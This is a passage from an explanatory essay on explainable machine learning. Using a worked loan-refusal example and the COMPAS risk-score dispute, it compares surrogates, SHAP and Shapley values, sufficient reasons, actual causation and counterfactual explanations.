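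A longer surrogate can agree with the algorithm more often. If eight of those ten people have no stable job and earn less than €2,000, adding "also refuse anyone without a stable job who earns less than €2,000" raises the agreement to 92 cases. The agreement also depends on who applies. If 20 of the 30 people with a default, instead of six, earned enough for a loan, the original surrogate would agree in only 70 cases, even though the bank had changed nothing.

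Rudin thinks the whole approach is unsound. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model, so any explanation of a true black box must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody can trust it in any particular case.

This is a good argument against giving Ana the surrogate as the reason for her refusal, but a less convincing one against all partial descriptions. "Anyone with a stable job, no recent default and at least €1,000 a month gets a loan" leaves out most of the rule, but it is exactly true of the people it covers. The reader needs to know where a description holds. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare surrogates with Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know that it fails at very large and very small scales. They think a surrogate can be very useful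 to experts who know its limits, but can mislead people who don't. They also complain that researchers rarely test where their surrogates fail.

### Changing one input for everyone

Another way to summarise a model is to draw a curve for each input. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence curve in 2001. To draw one for income, a researcher enters the same income, say €1,000, for every applicant in a sample, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model and averages the scores. The researcher then repeats this with €1,100, €1,200 and so on.

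For the loan rule, the curve for income correctly shows a straight line that rises 2 points per €100. The result for defaults is less helpful. If half the applicants have a stable job, going from no default to one lowers the average score by 20 points, but those with a stable job lose 25 and the others lose 15. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show the two groups.

Correlated inputs cause a worse problem, because the method then averages over combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Suppose the bank's rule was learned from data and contains a stray deduction of 40 points for anyone who has a default and earns more than €3,000. No past applicant fitted that description, so nothing in the training data corrected the error. When the researcher enters €3,100 for all 100 applicants, the 30 with a default lose 40 points each and the average drops by 12. The curve dips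 above €3,000, as if the bank penalised high earners, although the deduction has never affected an actual applicant.

Accumulated local effects, a method by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, avoids most of these imaginary people. At each income level, it makes small changes to income only for applicants who already earn about that much, and then adds up the effects. In this example the dip would disappear, but the program would still contain the deduction, which would affect any well-paid applicant with a default. The partial dependence curve describes how the program responds to any data someone might enter, while the accumulated local effects curve describes how it treats the people who usually apply.

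### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

COMPAS shows how hard it can be to describe a secret algorithm. Experts at Northpointe, now Equivant, designed it without machine learning. According to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, the tool combines answers to 137 questions. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes that the questionnaires for even the most secret risk assessment tools are freely available, but the companies hide the weights. Based on the documentation, Rudin thinks people could easily read the COMPAS formula if the company published it.

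Eric Loomis, the defendant mentioned earlier, challenged this secrecy before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, he argued that the judge's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not test the validity of a secret formula, the score relied on data about groups and not about him, and it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It allowed judges to consider the score so long as it does not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors. In their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the legal scholar Brandon Garrett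 on the irony that the judge is supposed to decide how much the score should count but understands it no better than the defence does.

In the same year, the news organisation ProPublica tried to find out from outside whether race affects the score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County and matched them with criminal records. They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated someone medium or high risk rather than low. A logistic regression is a formula that estimates the odds of an outcome from weighted inputs. After adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes, the severity of the charge and later reoffending, they found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The figure was 77% for the separate violent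 crime score.

This regression is a surrogate, and Rudin objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula that used only those two inputs could appear to use race, just as the model in Janzing and colleagues' example appears to use an input it ignores. ProPublica made this more likely by grouping defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). If scores fall steeply between 18 and 24, and black defendants in the youngest band are younger on average, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

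Rudin, Wang and Coker first tried to isolate the effect of age. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three scales built from the questionnaire. Only the two age terms can lower the score. So at any age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. If the published formula is right, a plot of those lowest scores against age should be a straight line.

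The plot was a curve in which each additional year lowered the violence score by about 0.2 up to the age of 22, but by less than 0.03 after 48. The researchers subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race hardly helped. For the general score, it reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

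Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that details such as how the formula transforms age did not belong there. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, they found somewhat clearer evidence that criminal history matters, which weakens their original claim that it matters little.

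Rudin's estimate of data errors also needs correcting. Rudin calculated that if staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. With 130 answers, the figure is about 73%. But Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and do not affect the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. With 26 answers and the same error rate, about 23% of violence scores would still rest on at least one wrong answer. Rudin and colleagues also found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had received the lowest possible violence score. From outside, they could not tell whether someone had entered his data wrongly or the formula had rated him that low on correct data.

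Stevenson and Slobogin agree that age matters most. In data on 4,020 defendants, age alone accounted for 57% of the variation in the violence score, criminal history for about 20%, and gender and race together for 10%. All seven of their factors together accounted for 72%. They admit that age may be a proxy for something they could not measure, such as employment, but think this makes little practical difference because young people get higher scores either way. That is reasonable if the worry is that judges will mistake youth for bad character. But the difference matters when describing the algorithm, because a young defendant with a steady job might score high if the formula uses age and low if it uses employment.

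The same gap in the data limits every reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 answers on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Their evidence shows that ProPublica's regression cannot establish that COMPAS uses race, but it does not show which inputs COMPAS uses.

ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants medium or high risk, but only 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white ones low risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year data, which made reoffending look more common than it was but barely changed these error rates. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*,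 written by criminologists, both reject the conclusion that the scores are biased. Rudin and colleagues add that a model using only age would look just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. So the unequal error rates describe the results of using COMPAS without revealing what is in its formula.

Publishing the COMPAS formula would settle most of this. Northpointe says that the agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its scoring process, but defendants do not. Rudin and colleagues say that by 2020 the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

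### Different rules, similar accuracy

On the Broward County data, the three-rule list from CORELS makes about as many mistakes of each kind as COMPAS does, although it uses only age, sex and prior offences. Different models often perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A researcher choosing five inputs from 30 has about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them may predict almost equally well.

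Suppose Ana's bank learns two rules from 1,000 past loans. One uses defaults, and the other uses late rent payments instead. Each rule is wrong about 100 borrowers, and 60 of these are the same people. Each is therefore wrong about 40 borrowers that the other gets right, so the rules give different answers for 80 borrowers. The bank could reasonably adopt either rule, but Ana might get a loan under one and be refused under the other.

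If the bank adopts the first rule, "a default lowers the score" is a true description of its model. It does not follow that defaults make people less likely to repay, or even that a lender needs to know about them, since the second rule predicts repayment just as well without them. The second rule might fit next year's records better, and if the bank switched to it, the old description would be false of the bank's model even if borrowers behaved as before. The Rashomon effect also makes Rudin's position more plausible, because when many models are equally accurate, at least one is more likely to be readable.

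Surrogates have the same problem, since many simple models can imitate a black box about equally well. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models of a given type that imitate COMPAS closely, and found the ones that depend on race the most and the least. That range is more informative than a single regression. If some close imitations barely use race, one cannot conclude from the data that COMPAS uses it. If every close imitation relied on race, ProPublica's claim would be much stronger, although race might still be standing in for the answers that nobody outside the company could see.

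## Why did the algorithm give this output for this case?

When Ana asks why the bank refused her, the answer depends on the contrast she has in mind. She may want to know why she was refused rather than approved, or why she was refused when Ben got a loan. Two people can clarify this in conversation, but a program that generates explanations needs the contrast chosen in advance. Different choices lead to different answers, all true of the same algorithm.

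People also want a short answer. Miller found that they rarely expect the complete cause of an event and pick one or two causes from what may be a very long list. Ana's list has only three entries, but explaining the output of a model with 300 inputs requires some method for choosing which to mention.

The cause of an output can also lie further back than the applicant's data. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, lists five places to look for the cause of the job applicant Nora's rejection: the training data, the learning process, the function the system learned, the conversion of Nora's CV into numbers, and the particular features of Nora that made the difference. Most methods deal only with the learned function or Nora's features. They take the algorithm and the recorded data as given and trace the output to particular inputs.

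### Fitting a formula around one case

The previous section's surrogates imitate a model over a whole population. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits one around a single case:

1. Make many copies of the case and change some of the inputs in each.
2. Run the model on the copies.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
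4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs.

The weights in the formula are the explanation. Suppose all the copies of Ana's application keep her income of €1,800. Her actual score is 31. It would be 21 without the stable job, 56 without the default, and 36 without either. If all four cases count equally, the best-fitting formula gives a stable job +15 points and a default −20. If the copy that differs from Ana in both respects counts for less, these values move towards +10 and −25, which are the effects of changing just one thing about her. Checking the explanation therefore requires knowing how LIME weighted the copies.

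The size of the changes also affects the weights. Suppose the copies vary Ana's income by at most €100 either way, and LIME fits its formula to the bank's decisions, not to the scores. None of these changes in income affects a decision, with or without the job or the default, so income gets no weight. Yet an income of €2,250 would have got her the loan. Tajouri and colleagues warn that such a formula describes the surrogate's behaviour near one case, not necessarily the original model's logic.

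### Dividing up the difference

An attribution assigns each input a number meant to measure its contribution to one output. Many methods do this by comparing the case with a baseline, which is a reference case or population. For example, the baseline could be an applicant with €2,000 a month, no stable job and no default, who scores 40, just enough to get a loan. Ana scores nine points less, and the attribution is meant to show how much of that difference is due to each of her inputs.

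We can change the baseline applicant's inputs to Ana's one at a time and record how the score changes. Lowering the income to €1,800 always lowers the score by 4 points. The effects of the other two changes depend on their order. If the stable job comes before the default, the job adds 20 points and the default subtracts 25. If the default comes first, it subtracts 15 points and the job adds 10. Averaging over all the orders gives −4 for income, +15 for the job and −20 for the default, which add up to −9.

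These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had cooperated. For input *i*, the formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. There are n inputs in total and |S| inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. In this example, v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have the baseline's, so the second bracket is the change in score when *i* joins S. For Ana's job this gives ⅓ × 20 + ⅙ × 20 + ⅙ × 10 + ⅓ × 10 = 15.

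Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the numbers add up to the whole difference between the case and the baseline.
- *Symmetry:* two inputs that make the same change to every set get the same number.
- *Null player:* an input that never changes anything gets zero.
- *Additivity:* if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, so are its attributions.

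The axioms do not determine v, though. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that the Shapley values are unique for a given v, and that a different v produces different values. So the proof cannot show that any particular way of filling in the missing inputs is right.

The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It normally uses the average output over a dataset as its baseline. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with an applicant whose estimated risk of default is 0.8. The average risk is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1.

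Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation because the number of input subsets grows quickly, from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast on every problem. Tools like SHAP therefore usually estimate the values from samples.

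### Compared with whom?

Now compare Ana with somebody better off, who earns €2,500 and has a stable job and no default. This applicant scores 70.

| Ana's input | Baseline: €2,000, no stable job, no default (score 40) | Baseline: €2,500, stable job, no default (score 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €1,800 | −4 | −14 |
| Stable job | +15 | 0 |
| One default | −20 | −25 |
| Total | −9 | −39 |

The algorithm and Ana's data are the same in both columns, but the explanations differ. In one, her stable job helped her considerably, while in the other it made no difference because the person she is compared with has one too. This is because one column explains why Ana fell short of someone who only just got a loan, and the other explains why she fell so far short of someone who got one easily.

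Whoever chooses the baseline therefore has a lot of influence over the answer. If the bank compared Ana with someone who had a €4,000 income, a stable job and one default, her income would get −44 and her default zero. The bank could then truthfully tell her that her default contributed nothing to the gap, even though she would have got the loan without it. A person checking an attribution needs to know the baseline as well as the numbers.

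Using an average over past applicants is still a choice, though it looks more neutral. If richer people start applying to the bank, the average income in the data rises and Ana's income gets a more negative number, although neither she nor the rule has changed. The average also may not match the comparison she has in mind, because the average applicant did not necessarily get a loan.

### Combinations that no applicant has

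Shapley values, like partial dependence curves, can depend on applicants who do not exist. The faulty rule from the previous section wrongly deducts 40 points from anyone who has a default and earns more than €3,000. The deduction applies neither to Ana nor to a baseline applicant who earns €3,200 and has a stable job, no default and a score of 84. But when the calculation adds the default before lowering the income, it scores a hypothetical applicant who has a default and earns €3,200. The deduction applies to that applicant, so the score drops to 19. As a result, the Shapley values are −45 for the default and −8 for income, whereas without the deduction they would be −25 and −28.

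One alternative accounts for the correlations between inputs by defining v(S) as the average score of real applicants who share Ana's values for the inputs in S. This calculation never uses made-up applicants, such as a highly paid one with a default, but it can give credit to an input that the algorithm doesn't use. Suppose the application form asks about housing, which isn't part of the rule, and the average score is 50 for all applicants and 44 for tenants. If Ana is a tenant and the calculation takes housing first, housing gets −6 for that order only because tenants tend to earn less.

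Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for changing the inputs independently. That seems right for describing the algorithm, since it corresponds to entering different values into the program. Averages over real applicants are better for predicting a score from partial information about a person. However, when the inputs are changed independently, an attribution for Ana can depend heavily on how the program treats people who have never applied. SHAP has caused confusion on this point because its formal definition averages over matching cases, while the common way of estimating it treats the inputs as independent.

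### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason explains an output without a baseline. It is a set of the case's inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that would lose this guarantee if any input were removed. For Ana's refusal, it is her income of €1,800 together with her one default. With these, she scores 31 if she has a stable job and 21 if she doesn't, so the bank refuses her either way. Neither fact alone guarantees the refusal, because on the same income she would have got the loan with a stable job and no default, and a high enough income would have made up for the default.

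Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call such a set an abductive explanation and note that it can be read as a rule: if the income is €1,800 and there is one default, refuse. Unlike a rule drawn from a surrogate, this rule holds without exception.

A program can find a sufficient reason by elimination. It starts with all of Ana's inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver either finds a combination of values for the freed inputs that would change the output or proves that none exists.

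1. Free the job. The solver finds no approval for someone with €1,800 and one default, so the job can stay free.
2. Free the default as well. The solver finds an approval with a stable job and no default, so the program fixes the default again.
3. Free the income instead. The solver finds an approval at €2,250, so the program fixes the income again.

The inputs that remain fixed form the sufficient reason. The number of searches grows only with the number of inputs, but a single search can be very hard. Létoffé and colleagues report that fast algorithms exist for several families of models and that the task is computationally hard for others. Sufficient reasons can also be long, because they must guarantee the output for all possible values, including combinations that no applicant has.

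A contrastive explanation, the counterpart of a sufficient reason, is a smallest set of inputs whose change could alter the output. Ana has two, her income alone and her default alone. Every sufficient reason must include at least one input from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the output could change while the inputs in the reason stayed fixed. This is why Ana's reason contains both her income and her default. Programs use this relationship to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

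The answer also depends on which output needs explaining. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends sufficient reasons from decisions to numerical outputs, where a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output similar. Ana's income and the default are sufficient for the refusal, so her job is irrelevant to it. But they aren't enough to keep her score within five points of 31, because losing her stable job would lower it by 10.

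### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang call an input irrelevant if it appears in no sufficient reason, and argue that Shapley values are misleading because they can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. The revised version of their article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, uses the example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will do with a decision tree. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none unless they study arts, in which case it predicts seven if they come from an urban household and four if they don't.

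The algorithm predicts one activity for an honours student who studies science and comes from an urban household. Her honours status alone guarantees this prediction. But when every combination of inputs is equally likely in the baseline, honours status gets a Shapley value of exactly 0, the urban household gets about +0.08, and science gets −0.5.

Honours status gets a value of zero because its effects cancel out. The average prediction over all types of student is about 1.4, and fixing honours status first lowers it to 1. If science is already fixed, the average is 0.5, and fixing honours status raises it to 1. When the critics change the predictions for arts students without honours from seven and four to three and two, honours status gets the largest value, even though the algorithm treats honours students the same as before.

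To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact Shapley values for every function that turns four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, except the two that always give the same answer. In 62% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 possible cases. This happened in about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input ranked highest in fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions look nothing like a model that anyone would use. The counts refute the idea that Shapley values always identify the inputs that matter to a decision, but they do not measure how often the values mislead people in practice.

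Ana's refusal has the same feature. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the baseline is the applicant who scores 40, the Shapley values are −⅓ for income, +⅙ for the job and −⅚ for the default. The job gets credit although it is irrelevant to her refusal. A defender of Shapley values can reply that, with Ana's income and no default, a stable job makes the difference between refusal and a loan. That is true, but it concerns somebody without Ana's default. So the critics are right to object if the bank presents +⅙ as the job's importance to this decision, but less convincing if it presents the number as one part of a comparison with a stated baseline.

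Létoffé and colleagues answer two other defences of SHAP. The first is that the counterexamples are artificial because their outputs jump between separate values. They respond with models that have smooth inputs and outputs, in which the only relevant input still gets a score of zero. The second, which they quote from recent work, is that SHAP has proved itself in leading journals and that the 2017 SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They rightly reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

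Their own solution keeps Shapley's formula but replaces v. A set of inputs has the value 1 if fixing those inputs guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. For Ana, income and the default get ½ each, and the job gets 0. This removes the misleading credit, but the numbers no longer show which way an input pushed the score or how far. They would be the same if Ana had missed the threshold by one point instead of nine.

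The new scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant inputs can be computed quickly in general. For complex models, the critics' tool, nuSHAP, therefore tests sets only against a sample of cases. A set that passes may still fail on a case outside the sample.

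Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match. Average similarity was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The tools can therefore give very different rankings, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking a user needs, because the researchers judge SHAP by their own definition of importance.

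Despite the dispute, the two approaches may be related. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves that searching for a small set of inputs that is both approximately sufficient and approximately necessary amounts to maximising a lower bound on a Shapley value in a two-player game.

### Refusals with several causes

Carl earns €1,000, has no stable job and has two recent defaults, so his score is 20 − 30 = −10 and he is refused a loan. If he asks whether the defaults caused the refusal, the obvious test is to clear them and run the program again. He then scores 20 and is still refused. If his income is raised to €2,000 instead, he scores 10 and is also refused. By this test, neither his income nor his defaults caused the refusal. But with both changes, he scores 40 and gets the loan.

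Lawyers and philosophers have long known that the "but for" test (would this have happened but for that?) fails when there is more than one cause. If two people each set a fire large enough to burn down a house, it would have burned down without either one of them. In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that handles such cases. They describe a situation by equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

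- The fact and the outcome both actually occurred.
- There is some way of setting the other variables so that changing the fact changes the outcome, while leaving the fact alone preserves it.
- No part of the fact would do on its own.

Carl's income and his defaults both count as causes of his refusal. If he had no defaults, he would be refused a loan with an income of €1,000 but would get one with €2,000, so his income can change the outcome. His defaults can too, because with an income of €2,000 he would get a loan without them but be refused with them.

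Halpern simplified the definition in 2015. The other variables may only keep the values they actually had, which makes it harder to find a cause in far-fetched circumstances. On this version, Carl's income and his defaults count as a cause only together. The practical conclusion is similar, since the bank would have to mention both to explain the refusal properly. If it mentioned only the defaults, Carl might spend years paying them off and be refused again.

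Both verdicts depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. At €3,500 a month Carl would get a loan despite his defaults, so if that income counts as a real alternative, his low income passes the simple "but for" test after all. A stable job and no defaults would also bring him to 40 at his present income. Halpern and Pearl let the analyst choose the variables and their possible values. As with the choice of baseline, a bank using their definition would have to state its assumptions.

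Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility in 2004. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the fact makes a difference. Ana's default has a responsibility of 1, because removing it is enough to get her the loan. Each of Carl's defaults has a responsibility of ½, because one other thing has to change first.

The definition can also take into account the order of events. Suppose the bank checks identity documents first and refuses anyone who fails, without calculating a score. Carl fails the check. If he had passed, his score would have led to a refusal anyway, so the failed check does not meet the "but for" test. Halpern and Pearl's method holds fixed the fact that the scoring step never issued a refusal. Passing the check would then have avoided the refusal, so the failed check is the cause and his income is not. Someone who could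 see only the system's inputs and outputs could not work this out, because reversing the two steps would not change any applicant's decision.

### Do attributions predict what a change would do?

People often treat attributions as predictions. They take a positive number to mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a number near zero to mean that changing the input would do nothing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that criteria for admitting patients with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

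When Ana is compared with the applicant who scores 70, her stable job gets an attribution of zero, even though losing it would lower her score by 10 points. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general under three assumptions.

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the numbers add up to the difference from the baseline, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case.
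- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The model could be any of a rich class, which contains every model that behaves in a given way near the case and follows simple connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these assumptions, a user who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the case. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as an input increases, and has a test that detects falling models at least 80% of the time. For some rising models, the test will also give the answer "falling" at least 80% of the time. The user could do just as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time.

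The proof uses models that behave differently near the case but get the same attribution. In the loan example, the original rule gives 36 points for Ana's income of €1,800 and 40 for the baseline of €2,000, so her income gets an attribution of −4. Under a second rule, the points for income might fall from 36 at €1,800 to 34 at €1,900, then rise to 40 at €2,000. Her income would still get −4, because the attribution depends only on the points at €1,800 and €2,000 and doesn't show how they change in between. But under the second rule, a €100 raise would lower her score by two points.

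The −4 is still a correct share of the difference between Ana and the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction. The theorem does not apply to someone who knows enough about the model's form. For example, if the bank discloses that each €100 always adds the same number of points, then −4 for €200 less does show what a raise would do. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so such shares may be more reliable as predictions for the models people actually train.

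Bilodeau and colleagues offer a proof and experiments as evidence against that hope. They prove that for a simple family of curves with one input, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time on average. They also trained small neural networks on five datasets of tables, including one about credit approval, and three of images. To check the attributions, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tables, LIME and the model's slope at the case sometimes did much better, probably because both describe the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

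Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change would do by running the model on changed inputs. In their example, a watermark might appear in ten pixels of an X-ray. If there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether changing those pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, but the outsider's test changes only Ana's income, in steps of €50, and needs only nine runs.

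## What would a person have had to change to get a different output?

An outsider could resubmit Ana's application with a slightly higher income each time and find that the bank would have lent her the money if she had earned €2,250 a month, with everything else the same. Ana can understand this answer without seeing the formula. It is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give one to everybody who receives an automated decision, good or bad. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

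Wachter and colleagues think such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. Different statements suit different purposes. For Ana, either a higher income or no default would have been enough to change the decision. If the default on her file belongs to a stranger, she needs to hear about it so she can contest it. If it is her own, she cannot undo it, and the income figure is more useful.

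Lenders can give these explanations without publishing their models, and applicants do not need to understand the models to use the explanations. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights, which would mean nothing to a student. The approach has also influenced the law. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that it can be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

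### Finding the nearest approval

Many changes would get Ana a loan, including an income of €10,000, but she will want to know about the small ones. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the actual case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two cases. λ is the weight given to reaching the desired output. The program raises λ until it finds a case whose output is close enough to y′.

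Suppose the output is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Removing Ana's default counts as a distance of 1, and adding €450 to her income counts as 1.5. Leaving her application unchanged then has a score of λ, because the distance is zero but the output is wrong by 1. Removing the default has a score of 1, and raising the income has a score of 1.5. The lowest score comes from changing nothing if λ is below 1, and from removing the default if λ is above 1. In the second case, the bank would tell Ana about the default.

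The result depends on how somebody chooses to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much applicants typically differ. For income, this is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income. If it is €300 at Ana's bank, an extra €450 counts as 1.5. At a bank where applicants' incomes vary more, it might be €600, so the same €450 would count as 0.75. That bank would tell Ana about her income instead, even if it used the same rule.

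*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes the same objection. Based on one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in a job, while based on a competitor's data, the figure might be $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it is for a particular applicant to earn more or to stay in a job.

The formula does not work for defaults. Most applicants have none, so the median and the median gap are both zero, and the program would have to divide by zero. Someone at the bank would have to choose a scale by hand.

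The law school example shows how much the choice can matter. The network predicted students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and LSAT (admission test) scores. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have raised one student's below-average prediction to average.

| Measure of distance | Earlier grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
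| Squared changes, not scaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by the median gap | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers are true of the network, but American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so nobody could have an average of 8.4. The last answer is the easiest to explain because it changes only the test score. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce answers like this, in which most inputs stay the same.

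### Changes that are possible

The nearest altered case may be impossible in practice. Researchers use almost the same search to fool image classifiers, finding changes that people can barely see but that make the classifier label a picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues note that these altered pictures seem to lie just outside the range of real images. They conclude that whether an altered case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

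Later methods therefore restrict the search. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausible cases, which could exist, from feasible changes, which the person could make. There may well be someone just like Ana but with a better credit score, but she cannot decide to have that score. It can change only through other things, such as her savings. A program can include rules that keep race fixed, allow age only to increase, and let a credit score change only through its causes.

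Giving several answers is another improvement. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points and keep the different results. This helps because a person may be unable to make the nearest change but able to make a slightly larger one. If Ana knows both options, she can decide whether to look for another €450 a month or wait until the default no longer counts as recent.

Some companies let people test how changes might affect an output. The American website Credit Karma, for example, has a simulator for credit scores. But Barocas and colleagues warn that people could reconstruct a model from the results of enough tests, so companies that want to keep their models secret are unlikely to allow many.

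### The power to choose an explanation

A bank that reports only one counterfactual can choose the one that suits it. If Ana's bank knows that its records of defaults are unreliable, it could give everyone the counterfactual about income. Ana would then receive a true explanation and never find out that her file contained a stranger's default. Barocas and colleagues also worry about discrimination, because a method that looks for easy changes could hide that a decision depended heavily on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

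Lenders have even more discretion when they offer loans at different interest rates. Suppose an applicant could get a high-interest loan by earning more, or a low-interest one by paying off some debt. The lender might mention only the extra income because the high-interest loan is more profitable. The applicant might then assume that no better rate is available.

A short explanation can also mislead people by what it leaves out. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who hears only "increase your income and reduce your debt" has no reason to avoid changing jobs, even if the model rewards long employment. A learned model also may not reward longer employment consistently. For example, it might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long could end up worse off.

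Even accurate advice can be bad for someone's life as a whole. For example, a person who needs better health insurance should probably not stay in a job just to qualify for a loan. To account for this, the lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to give them more control.

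They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they choose their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, and studying what refused applicants did to succeed later.

A defender of counterfactual explanations can reply that any short explanation leaves something out. Attributions give the bank similar freedom, since it can choose the baseline. The bank would have less discretion if a rule required it to report every input that could have reversed the decision if changed alone. For Ana, it would have to list her income and the default. The list might be long for a model with 300 inputs, but the bank could not leave out the default without breaking the rule.

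### Race and gender

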